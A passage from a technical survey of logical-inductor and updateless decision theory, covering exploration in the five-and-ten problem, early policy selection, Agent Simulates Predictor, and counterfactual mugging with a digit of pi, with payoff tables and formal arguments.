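Garrabrant considered another difficulty more serious. An agent can now take an action either because it looks best or because the exploration rule told it to, and other parties may be able to foresee the first but not the second. To show the effect, Garrabrant changed the utility to

U(n) = (A(n) + 100 · P_n("A(n) = 5")) / 1000

The agent still gains a little by taking the 10, but it gains far more if the market expects it to take the 5. This is close to Newcomb's problem, with a predictor whose beliefs are exactly the agent's own. With ε at 1%, the payoffs are:

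| | Market expects the 5 (99%) | Market expects the 10 (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the 5 | 0.104 | 0.006 |
| Agent takes the 10 | 0.109 | 0.011 |

Suppose the agent starts out taking the 5 almost every time and earning 0.104. Occasionally it explores and takes the 10. The market did not predict this, so the agent still gets the full reward for being expected to take the 5, and earns 0.109. The conditional expectations come to reflect this difference, and the agent switches to the 10. Market prices then shift to predict the 10, and the agent's earnings drop to 0.011. Exploring does not lead the agent back to the 5, because an unexpected 5 now earns only 0.006.

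The estimates accurately measure the result of an action that nobody foresaw, but not how the agent would fare if it were known for taking the 5. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to an applicant for a security guard job. Even an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character may not foresee a single random theft, so random thefts could teach the applicant that stealing is worthwhile, even though an applicant with a habit of stealing would not get the job. For similar reasons, Garrabrant expected an exploring agent to learn to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an equally capable agent that tries to imitate it.

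Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, proved a similar result for agents that learn the value of each action from the rewards it brings. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor expects one-boxing with the same probability that the agent's policy gives it. Always taking one box earns 10, and always taking both earns 5. But whatever the agent's current policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. If the agent keeps trying both actions, so that its estimates become accurate, and increasingly takes the action it rates higher, the only policy it can settle on is two-boxing.

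If the agent does not explore forever, Bell and colleagues' theorem no longer rules out one-boxing, since the agent may never discover that two-boxing pays more. So the exploration that helps the agent in the five-and-ten problem also leads it away from the better policy here.

An agent that compares whole policies can avoid the five-and-ten problem if it knows the payoffs. Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that ranks policies by the lowest expected payoff its hypotheses allow. They tested it on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. It took only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy. But they gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, while the agents in Garrabrant's examples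 have to learn from experience what each option is worth.

### Exploring where others can see it

In early policy selection, the agent explores by drawing a policy at random, and the draw is unpredictable only to the selection stage, m = f(n). A predictor that can recompute the prices of stage m can work out which policy the agent drew. If f grows slowly enough, the traders at stage n can also work this out.

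This changes what the agent learns in Garrabrant's second example. When it draws the policy "always take the 5", P_n gives the 5 a probability of nearly 100%, and the agent earns about 0.105. When it draws "always take the 10", it earns about 0.010. The early stage learns both figures and selects the 5. Mixing the two policies would not do better. If the agent takes the 5 with probability q and P_n assigns it that same probability, the average payoff is (10 + 95q)/1000, which is highest when q is 1. The predictor could also be much weaker than the agent, as in Agent Simulates Predictor, as long as the predictor can compute stage m.

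The agent also gets the original five-and-ten problem right. A rich trader at stage m can bet that the policy "always take the 10" earns nothing, but the agent sometimes draws that policy, and then the trader loses the bet. Demski concludes in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* that the agent converges to taking the 10.

It can do so even if the later prices are wrong in the way Garrabrant described. The policy "take whichever action P_n rates higher" doesn't explore at stage n, so a rich trader could keep the agent taking the 5. The early stage would learn that this policy earns 0.5 and that "always take the 10" earns 1. In problems where the best action varies, this remedy may not be available, and the agent might need a policy that both consults P_n and explores at stage n.

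Exploring visibly over single actions would be simpler, but Demski notes in the discussion of *Predictable Exploration* that the agent would learn nothing from it about when to randomise. An agent needs to randomise in Death in Damascus, an older puzzle that Bell and colleagues also study. The agent chooses between two cities, and Death goes to the one where it expects the agent to be. The agent gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 otherwise. If Death can foresee the choice, the agent gets 0 in either city, whereas choosing at random with equal odds gets it 5 on average. An agent that explores over policies can try one that uses a self-referential sentence about P_n as a coin. A predictor with the beliefs of stage n can't predict how that coin will land.

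### How often the agent must explore

These claims are about the limit, and they assume that the agent tries each policy infinitely often. It must do so on every efficiently computable set of problems, as *Density Zero Exploration* showed for actions. The claims also assume that nothing punishes exploration itself, so they don't cover Troll Bridge, where the troll punishes it.

The agent explores when a certain sentence is true, so guaranteeing infinitely many trials requires showing that infinitely many of these sentences are true. Suitable probabilities don't guarantee this by themselves, because the draws are only pseudorandom. Suppose a share of the kth sentence costs about 1/k dollars and only finitely many of the sentences are true. A trader that sells one share of each collects about 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … dollars, which grows without limit, and pays out only finitely often. A logical inductor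 does not allow this, so infinitely many of the sentences must be true.

*A Difficulty With Density Zero Exploration* (2018) identifies a gap in the argument when the trader learns the results late. If the trader keeps selling before the results arrive, it could owe an unlimited amount. If it waits for each result before selling again, it may sell only the 1st, 2nd, 4th and 8th shares and so on, and collect no more than $2 in total. A later update to the post closes the gap by assuming a bound on the delay that a program can compute fast enough. The argument then applies to a sparser set of problems, chosen so that results arrive in time.

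Under early policy selection, results arrive very late. With the base-2 logarithm, the payoffs from the problems in batch 20 reach the market only after stage one million. Policies chosen that late apply only to problems whose numbers have more than a million binary digits. An error that only these payoffs would correct could therefore last longer than any real machine could run.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) later made testing part of the definition of a rational agent. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a payoff, and the agent estimates its own payoff. If an efficiently computable hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the payoffs in those tests fall short of the promises by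 a total that grows without limit. In the long run, the agent's estimates also must not exceed its earnings on average.

An agent that takes the 5 forever and expects 0.5 does not meet this standard. The hypothesis "take the 10 and earn 1" always promises more than the agent expects, and every test of it yields the promised 1. The agent must therefore raise its estimate to 1, and it must take the 10 almost always to earn that much on average. It doesn't have to test hypotheses that promise no more than it already expects, so it can waste less effort than an agent that explores at random. But if a hypothesis recommends a disastrous action and keeps promising a high payoff, the agent still has to test it.

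## Agent Simulates Predictor: Newcomb's problem with a slower predictor

Agent Simulates Predictor is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. Gary Drescher proposed it in April 2010 and credits Dai and others with earlier Prisoner's Dilemma cases that raise a similar difficulty. In Garrabrant's variant of the five-and-ten problem, by contrast, the predictor has exactly the agent's beliefs.

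The predictor relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions and how much it can compute, without simulating the agent. The agent follows updateless decision theory and works out the prediction by simulating the predictor in full. It then gives that prediction probability 1 whichever action it conditions on, so taking both boxes looks better by $1,000. The predictor can follow this reasoning without a simulation, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent, unable to calculate the prediction, might have taken one box and got $1,000,000.

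One response is that the agent is right to take both boxes, because the prediction is fixed and doesn't depend on what the agent decides. Drescher answered that this is true only in the sense of "depend" that updateless decision theory used at the time. The problem raises doubt about whether an agent should rely on that sense, so the doubt can't be settled by appealing to the theory.

### A version with proofs

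*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives two exact versions of the problem, one due to Vladimir Slepnev. Both use Peano arithmetic and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger, and it proves that Peano arithmetic is sound, meaning that whatever Peano arithmetic proves about numbers is true. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000. If it finds none, it tries $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the action named in the first proof it finds.

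Suppose the agent searches ZFC proofs up to some large length N, while the predictor searches proofs in Peano arithmetic and fills the box if it finds one showing that the agent takes one box. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes one box if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that it does. The "if" part holds because ZFC proves Peano arithmetic sound. The "only if" part holds because the agent's program finishes after a finite number of steps, each of which can be verified in Peano arithmetic. So the agent finds a proof that taking one box leads to $1,000,000. It can't find a proof that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000 unless ZFC is inconsistent. The agent therefore takes one box, which the predictor has filled.

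If the axioms are swapped, the predictor searches ZFC proofs up to length N and the agent searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic. The predictor's search is finite, so Peano arithmetic can prove its outcome. If the predictor fills the box, the agent finds a proof that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, so it takes both. If the predictor leaves the box empty, the best result the agent can prove is $1,000 for taking both, so it still takes both. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

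A commenter on the post notes that the second agent can't prove the predictor's axioms consistent, so one could argue that it should take both boxes. They still found it worrying that the agent proves "if I take one box, I get $0" and doesn't prove "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000". The first statement is true because the box is empty. But the box is empty only because the agent takes both, and the agent uses the statement as if it described what a one-boxer would get.

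### A version with logical inductors

The second agent has more time than the predictor but weaker axioms. In *Logical Time*, Demski points out that for logical inductors these two advantages are more or less the same, because an inductor eventually learns to predict what stronger axioms would prove. Demski's version of the problem therefore compares the agent and the predictor by computing time alone. The agent has time to compute market stage n, and the predictor only stage g(n), where g(n) is less than n. The predictor fills the opaque box according to q, its price for the sentence "the agent takes one box".

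A slow predictor can still be accurate. *Logical Time* uses the example of Parfit's Hitchhiker, in which a traveller stranded in the desert asks for a lift and promises to pay later. The driver is an expert at reading faces and gives the lift only to people who will keep the promise. The driver can't compute the traveller's thoughts, but has met many similar people. In the same way, a fairly early market stage can learn from smaller instances of a problem what a much later agent will do, as long as the agent settles into a reliable pattern. Its forecast can still be wrong, because it doesn't run the agent's whole computation.

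Suppose the predictor puts $1,000,000 × q in the opaque box. An agent that acts on P_n can calculate q exactly, so it treats the contents of the box as fixed. It then takes both boxes whatever q is, like the causal agent in Newcomb's problem.

Exploration over single actions reinforces this choice, as in Garrabrant's variant. The predictor doesn't foresee the exploration, so even an agent that starts out taking one box learns that taking both pays $1,000 more and switches. If it explores 1% of the time, q then falls to about 0.01, and the agent usually gets $11,000. If the predictor fills the box only when q is at least 0.95, the box ends up empty and the agent usually gets $1,000. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018) describes the same drift towards $1,000. Garrabrant notes in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that a much more powerful predictor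 would foresee the exploration too, so the agent would learn that taking one box pays more and the drift would not occur.

Facing the problem many times doesn't help the agent. Taking one box in problem n may lead the predictor to expect one-boxing in later problems, but the agent counts only its utility in problem n.

### Choosing the policy before the prediction

With early policy selection, the agent chooses its policy at stage f(n), which can come well before g(n). For example, if f is the base-2 logarithm and g is the square root, both rounded down, then on problem 1,500,000 the agent selects its policy at stage 20 and the predictor makes its prediction at stage 1,224. The policy acts on the prices of stage 1,500,000.

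The predictor passes stage 20 on the way to stage 1,224, so it can work out the agent's policy. At stage 20 the market has not had time to calculate q, so its estimate of q can differ between policies. For q to reflect the policy, though, traders at stage g(n) need enough time to repeat the selection, so f(n) must be more than one stage earlier than g(n).

Let c be the chance that a policy takes one box, and suppose the predictor's price q comes out equal to c. If the predictor fills the box in proportion to q, the average payoff is

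$1,000,000c + $1,000(1 − c) = $1,000 + $999,000c.

This is highest when c is 1, so the best policy is to always take one box. If the predictor instead puts in the whole $1,000,000 whenever q is at least 95%, the average payoff is $1,000,000 + $1,000(1 − c) when c is at least 95% and $1,000(1 − c) otherwise.

| Chance of taking one box | Predictor fills the box in proportion to q | Predictor fills the box if q is at least 95% |
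|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 50% | $500,500 | $500 |
| 94% | $940,060 | $60 |
| 95% | $950,050 | $1,000,050 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

With the 95% cutoff, the best policy takes both boxes one time in twenty, using a self-referential sentence as a source of randomness that the predictor can't foresee. This earns only $50 more on average than always taking one box. If the chance that q slips below the cutoff is more than 1 in 20,000, the policy loses more than it gains. Demski therefore has the agent aim slightly above 95%.

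An early market stage may be unable to distinguish $1,001,000 from $1,000,000. If utilities are rescaled so that $1,001,000 counts as 1, then $1,000,000 counts as about 0.999. The formula for E_m uses thresholds up to (m − 1)/m, and before stage 1,001 all of them are below both values. If f is the base-2 logarithm, the agent could tell the two amounts apart only in problems whose numbers have more than 300 digits.

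The policy can also respond to the prediction, because P_n reveals it, so the opaque box is in effect transparent. Suppose an agent tries to exploit a predictor with a 95% cutoff by taking both boxes when the opaque box is full and only the opaque box when it is empty. Then "the agent takes one box" is true exactly when its price at stage g(n) is below 95%. This is another sentence about its own price, so the price settles near 95% and the sentence is true about 95% of the time. The agent gets nothing in those cases, because the box it takes is empty, and $1,001,000 in the other 5%, for an average of only about $50,050.

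The opposite policy takes one box if the opaque box is full and both if it is empty. It makes either prediction come true, so the agent might get $1,000,000 every time or $1,000 every time, depending on the predictor's initial prediction. Always taking one box avoids this risk.

*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes a different inductor agent that also takes one box and doesn't need to explore. The agent's designer supplies a finite list of functions that each take an agent as input and return a payoff. The agent discards functions whose outputs don't match the payoffs it actually receives, then uses the remaining function that offers the highest payoff. The true function for this problem returns a far higher payoff for "always take one box" than for "always take both", so the agent learns to copy the one-box strategy.

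The list has to be finite, because this kind of optimism fails badly on an infinite one. Suppose that pressing a button always gives the agent a shock, and that for every number k the list has a function on which the button gives k shocks and then a reward on every later press. The agent keeps pressing, because after any number of shocks the list still has a function on which the next press gives a reward. Early policy selection doesn't need to be given such functions, because the market at stage f(n) estimates the payoff of each policy.

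### Why proof search may have no suitable moment

A proof-based agent might try the same thing by choosing its policy after a short search. Demski considers this in the discussion of *Predictable Exploration*. The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic. The predictor has much less time, but it may also use the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It fills the box if it proves that the agent takes one box.

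An agent that stopped its search very early would succeed. It could prove that if it takes one box, there is a short proof for the predictor to find that it does so, and it therefore gets $1,000,000. It wouldn't have to trust the predictor's extra axiom, because only the existence of the proof matters. But an agent that always stopped this early would do badly in problems where longer thought helps.

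To stop early only where this helps, the agent has to prove that waiting would cost it the $1,000,000. Two conditions must hold at the same proof length:

- It is early enough for the agent to prove that the predictor could still prove what it does if it acted now.
- It is late enough for the agent to have checked that the predictor reaches no false conclusions in its limited time. Otherwise the agent can't rule out that by waiting it would get the money in both boxes.

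Demski thought it very unlikely that any proof length meets both conditions, because of a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The theorem implies that the agent has no quick, general way to guarantee that the predictor's proofs can be trusted. The agent could check them one by one, but that would probably take too long for it to act early. Demski argued this informally and did not work out the bounds.

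A logical inductor can become confident in a predictor that uses stronger axioms without a guarantee, by learning from cases that have already been settled. Demski therefore thought there was quite likely a window of suitable stages, late enough for the inductor to trust the predictor and early enough for the predictor to foresee the choice. If f grows without limit but far more slowly than g, f(n) should eventually enter this window and stay there, though nobody has calculated how large n must be.

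If g grows more slowly than f, the agent has the original problem again. For example, if g is the logarithm of the logarithm, the predictor in problem 1,500,000 reaches only stage 4. The agent can calculate the prediction before it selects a policy at stage 20, and it will choose to take both boxes. How slowly f should grow therefore depends on the slowest predictor the agent needs to influence.

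### Harder variants

Drescher proposed two changes to the problem to test agents that succeed by stopping early. In the first, the agent gets nothing unless it outputs a full simulation of the predictor before it announces its choice. Early policy selection can handle this because stage f(n) can select the policy "simulate the predictor, output the simulation, then take one box", and the policy does the long calculation afterwards. The predictor can foresee the final choice without knowing what the simulation will contain.

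In the second, the simulation is the key to an encrypted description of the problem, so the agent learns the rules only by learning the prediction. Stage f(n) then has to choose a policy without knowing the rules. It could do this, since it already ranks policies for an unspecified problem x. But it would need to find a general policy, such as one that reads the rules and then acts as the agent would have wanted others to predict, and it would need enough experience of similar problems to learn that such a policy does well.

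In all these versions, the predictor responds to the agent's policy and has no payoff of its own. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* replaces it with a human player who does. The human and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor and writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write 1. The agent does so, and the human gets $9 despite being the weaker reasoner. If the agent instead committed early to writing 5, this human would still write 9 and both would get nothing.

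### Planting flowers

The predictor can control something other than money, such as whether the agent exists. In a problem that Demski also uses to test early policy selection, someone builds an agent to plant flowers but gives it an arbitrary utility function, and planting lowers its utility. The creator examines the program carefully and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. Suppose existing is worth 10 to the agent, not existing is worth 0, and planting subtracts 3.

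An agent that takes its existence for granted compares 7 for planting with 10 for refusing, and refuses. The creator foresees this and never runs the program, so it gets 0, whereas a program that plants flowers gets 7. The problem has the same structure as Agent Simulates Predictor, with existence in place of the $1,000,000 and the 3 saved by not planting in place of the $1,000. In both problems, the agent that gives something up by following the policy also gets the benefit.

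A program can make a choice even if nobody runs it, because what it would output is a mathematical fact either way. The creator's decision depends on a forecast of that output. U(n) then has to give a value to worlds in which the creator doesn't run the agent. If the market prices at stage f(n) leave the creator's decision uncertain, the agent compares 7 with 0 and selects a policy of planting. A slow enough f keeps the decision uncertain.

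This no longer works if the agent's existence follows from something the market has already been given. A designer might well include axioms about the agent in the deductive process, or add its sensor readings as they come in. Even a reading such as "the camera shows a grey wall" implies that an agent with a camera exists. If such a sentence is on the list before stage f(n), the market prices the agent's existence at nearly $1, and the agent compares 7 with 10 and selects refusal. A creator who examines the program and its axioms will then decide not to run it. The axiom that the agent exists is then false, but the program still uses it.

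Making f slower does not reliably fix this, because an axiom can be on the list from the first stage, whereas a distant digit of π stays unknown until the market has had time for a long calculation. The designer could keep sensor readings out of the early stages and give them only to the policy, as part of its input. Axioms about the agent are harder to leave out, because estimating each policy's consequences at stage f(n) requires information about how the program works. The designer would have to include facts about what the program outputs while leaving out the fact that someone is running it.

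## Counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, and XOR blackmail

In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent that commits early to taking one box ends up richer than one that doesn't. Counterfactual mugging is harder to accept, because the agent that keeps to its policy hands over money and gets nothing back. In this puzzle, which Vladimir Nesov published in 2009, a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega tells the agent the result and asks for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The agent knows these rules when Omega asks for the money.

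Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. Omega says that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8, and asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to an agent that would pay in the even case. An agent with enough time can calculate the digit and see that it could never have been odd.

### Where the agent stops paying

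*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses a coin toss and a reward of ten times the payment. At that ratio, the agent pays $100 if the digit is even, and receives $1,000 if the digit is odd and it would have paid had the digit been even.

Let p be the probability that the market gives to an odd digit at the selection stage, f(n). The policy "pay when asked" is then worth

1,000p − 100(1 − p) = 1,100p − 100

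dollars on average, and refusing is worth nothing. Paying is better when p is above 1/11, or about 9.1%. With Nesov's $10,000 reward, it is better whenever p is above 1/101.

Suppose the digit is in fact even. The table shows what the agent would select at different stages of the market. The stage numbers and prices are invented.

| Selection stage | p | Value of "pay when asked" | Policy selected |
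|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | $450 | Pay |
| 500 | 50% | $450 | Pay |
| 1,000,000 | 30% | $230 | Pay |
| 1,000,100 | 10% | $10 | Pay |
| 1,000,110 | 9% | −$1 | Refuse |
| 1,001,000 | 1% | −$89 | Refuse |

As the market works out the digit, p falls towards zero, and the agent stops paying once p drops below 1/11. Demski concluded in 2017 that early policy selection learns to pay as long as the coin is too hard for the market to compute by stage f(n). The agent knows the digit by the time it acts, but the policy "pay when asked" does not depend on the digit.

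People disagree about whether an agent should pay. Before it knew the digit, the agent would have welcomed the deal and rewritten itself to pay if it could. Once Omega asks, the agent knows that paying will gain it nothing. Nesov thought an AI should pay, but changed position more than once about whether a human should.

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) makes paying look worse by having Omega return every week with the same digit. Under the agent's early beliefs, each visit has an expected value of $450, so an agent that always uses those beliefs pays forever. After a hundred weeks, it has paid $10,000 for the sake of a world it knows is impossible. Demski expects many readers would feel foolish for paying by then, and more so with a digit of pi than with a coin.

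An agent that selects its policy early would still eventually stop paying, because f(n) grows until it reaches a stage by which the market has determined the digit. If f is the base-2 logarithm and the market has determined the digit by stage 40, the agent stops paying at problem 2^40, which it would reach after about 21 billion years at one problem a week.

### Who gains from the commitment

Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) separates all-upside problems, such as Agent Simulates Predictor, from mixed-upside problems, such as counterfactual mugging. In an all-upside problem, the agent that makes the updateless choice benefits from it. In a mixed-upside problem, only versions of the agent in other possible worlds benefit, and the agent no longer believes in those worlds by the time it has to choose.

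A commenter objected that the gains go to a different possible self in both cases. An agent that finds the opaque box empty and still takes only that box gets nothing for it. But such an agent would almost never find the box empty, whereas Omega asks for $100 whenever the digit is even, whatever the agent's policy. Demski agreed, and described an all-upside commitment as one that rules out some possible worlds in a way that is definitely an improvement, while a mixed-upside commitment is a gamble.

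Varying the early probabilities shows which kind a problem is. In Agent Simulates Predictor, always taking one box beats always taking both, whatever probabilities the early market assigns to the values of a digit of pi. In the mugging, the better policy changes at p = 1/11. This matters for an agent built on a logical inductor, because it has no single prior that determines what p should be.

Early policy selection makes updateless choices both in all-upside problems and in others. The inductor agent in *Asymptotic Decision Theory* picks the function with the highest estimated payoff and handles only all-upside problems. Demski suggested using two mechanisms, one with strong guarantees for all-upside problems and another with weaker guarantees for the rest, but later reported no significant progress from dividing the problem this way.

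Garrabrant's secret bit, from the problem with the 5 and the 10, is also mixed-upside. The agent gives up 5 when the bit is 0 to collect a reward when the bit is 1. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant argues that this happens all the time in ordinary life. Poker players face this choice, and so do people who are asked questions. Those who have no secret may still refuse to answer, despite some social harm, so that their refusal reveals nothing when they do have one.

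Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game that they regard as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability q that the card is High, and Alice loses q² dollars. The rules reward Bob for stating his true belief, and he understands how Alice thinks.

If Alice draws a Low card, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she always does this, Bob will know that any card she hides is High, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a High card, or 50 cents a game on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents every time. Hiding a Low card is therefore like paying Omega, because it costs Alice 25 cents and would have saved her 75 cents if the card had been High.

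### Knowing that the coin is hard

A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* examined whether an agent with little computing time can reason about the mugging, using an agent that relies on proofs instead of market prices. The agent considers only short proofs. Omega can use medium-length proofs, which are enough to simulate the agent, and settling the coin takes a long proof. If the coin is favourable, Omega pays $10,000 provided it has proved the statement "if the coin is unfavourable, the agent pays".

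For each action, the agent looks for a short proof of what it would get with either result of the coin, and adds the two amounts. For paying, it finds −$100 and $10,000, a total of $9,900. Refusing would be better only if it also brought the $10,000, which would require Omega to prove the statement about paying. But if the agent refuses, Omega can also prove the refusal. Together, the two proofs would show that the coin is favourable, which by assumption no medium-length proof can do. So refusing earns nothing, and the agent pays.

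The commenter then pointed out that the agent can't complete this argument itself, because it doesn't know that the coin is hard. As far as it knows, a medium-length proof could show that the coin is favourable. Omega could then prove "if the coin is unfavourable, the agent pays" about any agent, since an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and it would reward even agents that refuse. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove that medium-length proofs never reach a contradiction, which it can't do with only short proofs. It therefore pays only because it fails to work out what would happen if it refused. The commenter expected logical inductors to have the same difficulty.

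Demski replied that an inductor can guess that a coin is hard without a proof, based on cryptographic assumptions or experience with similar coins. For example, the time taken to settle many earlier digits of pi is evidence about how long the next one will take. If an agent has no way to tell whether a coin is hard, Demski thought it should give some weight to the coin being easy.

The agent can be quite unsure that the coin is too hard for Omega to settle by proof and still pay. Let h be its probability that the coin is too hard, and suppose the two parities are equally likely. At the smaller stakes, paying has an expected value of $450. Refusing brings $1,000 only if the coin is both favourable and easy, so its expected value is 500(1 − h) dollars. Paying is better when h is above 10%.

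The commenter conceded that an inductor might quickly become confident that the coin is hard, but said the agent could then choose a successor program on a small computing budget, much as in Garrabrant's 2016 proposal. That program would pay Omega, but if someone instead offered a bet on the digit, it would calculate the digit before betting. Demski answered, as Dai had in 2016, that a choice made so early might be terrible.

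### Averaging over many digits

An agent could instead ignore early beliefs and judge each strategy by how it does over a long series of muggings. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* calls this average decision theory. In each problem, the agent calculates what its average payoff so far would have been under each strategy on a finite list. It switches only if another strategy's average beats its current strategy's by more than a margin ε, which prevents it from switching back and forth forever.

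Demski proves that this works if the average payoff of each strategy approaches a limit and early mistakes don't affect that limit, so that two strategies that agree from some problem onwards have the same one. The agent's average payoff then also approaches a limit, at most ε below that of the best strategy on the list. If one early mistake has effects that last forever, the theorem doesn't apply, and the agent ignores those effects when it chooses.

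Suppose the muggings use consecutive digits of pi, about half of which are odd. A strategy of paying then earns an average of $450 per problem, so the agent pays. It can pay even if it already knows the current digit, because it judges the strategy by the whole series.

The answer depends on which series the designer chooses. If the series includes only the problems with even digits, paying averages −$100 and the agent refuses, even though Omega makes the same request about the same digit. If a share s of the digits is odd, paying averages 1,100s − 100 dollars, so s replaces the probability p and the agent stops paying at 1/11 as before. Demski compares the series to a prior and suggests preferring a broader series unless there is a reason not to, but has no rule for identifying the correct one.

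The best series depends on how Omega chooses its digits. If Omega runs the procedure only when it already knows that the digit is even, nobody ever receives the $1,000, and an agent should refuse the offer even if it can't calculate the digit itself. In the comments on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski calls such an Omega a cheapskate. If Omega chooses fairly, paying may make sense even when the fact is easy to check. A participant in the discussion *should logical probabilities be updateless too* imagines an Omega that gives a reward if a certain digit of pi is 0, 2 or 5, having picked those numbers because people have ten fingers. Another participant replies that if this was verifiably the only reason, the agent should treat the reward as having a 30% chance, even for the 10th digit of pi.

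Early policy selection already does some averaging, because it ranks policies for an unspecified problem x in a batch. If each problem uses a different digit, at stage 20 the agent judges "pay when asked" over about a million digits at once. The price of "the digit in problem x is odd" can stay near 50% even if traders have worked out some of those digits. If the traders learn that Omega picks even digits 95% of the time, the price falls to 5%, paying is worth −$45, and the agent refuses. The result still depends on which problems share a batch, which the designer's choice of f and the order of the problems determine.

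### Universal inductors

Researchers also tried to give the agent a genuine prior over mathematics. A universal inductor is roughly a logical inductor that is given no theorems, and its prices form a proper probability distribution at every stage. Conditioning it on the theorems of Peano arithmetic gives a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic. An updateless agent could then choose its policy using the unconditioned probabilities and treat the theorems as observations.

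The attempt fails because a universal inductor can predict the digits of pi without any theorems. The unconditioned distribution is uncertain about which axioms hold, but it is not uncertain about what a given program outputs. A short program generates the binary digits of pi, so in the limit the inductor gives the whole infinite sequence some positive probability c. Let r_k be the total probability of all sequences that match pi for the first k digits and depart from it later. Once the inductor has seen those k digits, its probability that the rest also match is

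c / (c + r_k).

As k grows, r_k shrinks to zero and this probability approaches 1. For example, if c is 0.001 and r_k is 0.00001, it is about 99%. An agent that uses these beliefs after seeing enough of the sequence will not be ignorant of the distant digit that Omega asks about. Stopping the universal inductor early would keep the agent ignorant, but only because the inductor lacked computing time, as in early policy selection, so leaving out the theorems would achieve nothing.

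*Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018), written under the pseudonym Diffractor and based on a discussion with Demski, points out that knowing the digit in advance could even help the agent. If the digit is odd, the agent knows that Omega won't ask it for money, so it can adopt the policy of paying, which costs it nothing, and collect $1,000. If the digit is even, it can adopt the policy of refusing and lose nothing. If odd and even digits are equally common, this earns $500 on average, compared with $450 for always paying. But it works only if Omega leaves the agent's knowledge of the real digit intact when it imagines an even digit.

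### A world in which the digit is different

When the digit is odd, Omega still has to determine what the agent would do if it were even. Nesov pictured this as surgery on the agent's program. Suppose the program calculates the 10,001st digit, which is 5, and pays only if the result is odd. Omega replaces the calculation with the answer "even" and runs the altered program. The altered program doesn't pay, so Omega gives the agent nothing.

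With a coin toss, Omega can change the report of how the coin landed. But a calculation of pi may be spread through a program in an unrecognisable form, so it isn't clear what Omega should replace. A commenter on Nesov's post argued that there is no objective answer to what the agent would do if the digit were different, because the answer depends on how Omega makes the replacement. A participant in *should logical probabilities be updateless too* argued similarly that if the digit is odd, an agent that checks it would find that out, so nothing follows about what the agent would do after finding the digit to be even.

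Others in that discussion proposed that Omega compare proofs. If the digit is odd, one can prove both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", because the condition is false. Omega would believe the statement whose proof is much shorter. For an agent that simply pays when asked, the first statement has a short proof from the agent's program, while proving the second requires calculating the digit. This rule fails if the digit is easier to analyse than the agent, because the shortest proof of either statement may then rely on the digit being odd and show nothing about the agent.

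Diffractor argues that the problem is worse for an inductor. Its traders include programs that calculate pi by every efficient method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Some work on encrypted data, some estimate the digits by random sampling, and some check their own results and report an error if anything has changed. If Omega alters one calculation, the others contradict it. To keep the results consistent, Omega would have to change more and more of mathematics, and Diffractor concludes that there is no clean description of a world in which only the digit differs.

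Omega could still alter the most obvious calculations and leave the rest. Suppose the digit is odd and Omega does this to two inductors that both assign high probability to odd. In inductor A, most of the money belongs to traders whose calculations Omega fails to notice. The altered A still assigns high probability to odd, so it would pay, and the real A receives the reward. In inductor B, Omega's changes reach most of the traders. The altered B assigns high probability to even and refuses, so the real B gets nothing.

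In reality, A and B hold the same beliefs and do the same things, and Omega treats them differently because of how they calculate. Diffractor therefore calls the problem unfair. Demski and colleagues use a similar standard of fairness, under which an agent's payoff may depend on its behaviour but not on how it thinks. Their coin-toss version of the mugging meets that standard.

The case for paying is stronger than this may suggest. The policy "pay when asked" takes a set of prices as input and pays regardless of what they are, so Omega finds that the agent would pay however it alters the prices. Altering the digit also shouldn't change which policy the agent selects, as long as the market at stage f(n) has not yet determined the digit. A and B differed because they already knew the digit when they chose their policies.

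Omega can also avoid the difficulty by asking what the agent would do if told that the digit was even. As the commenter on Nesov's post observed, that question has a definite answer, which Omega can find by running the agent's program on that message. But this may be a different problem, since an agent that checks the message could discover that it is false.

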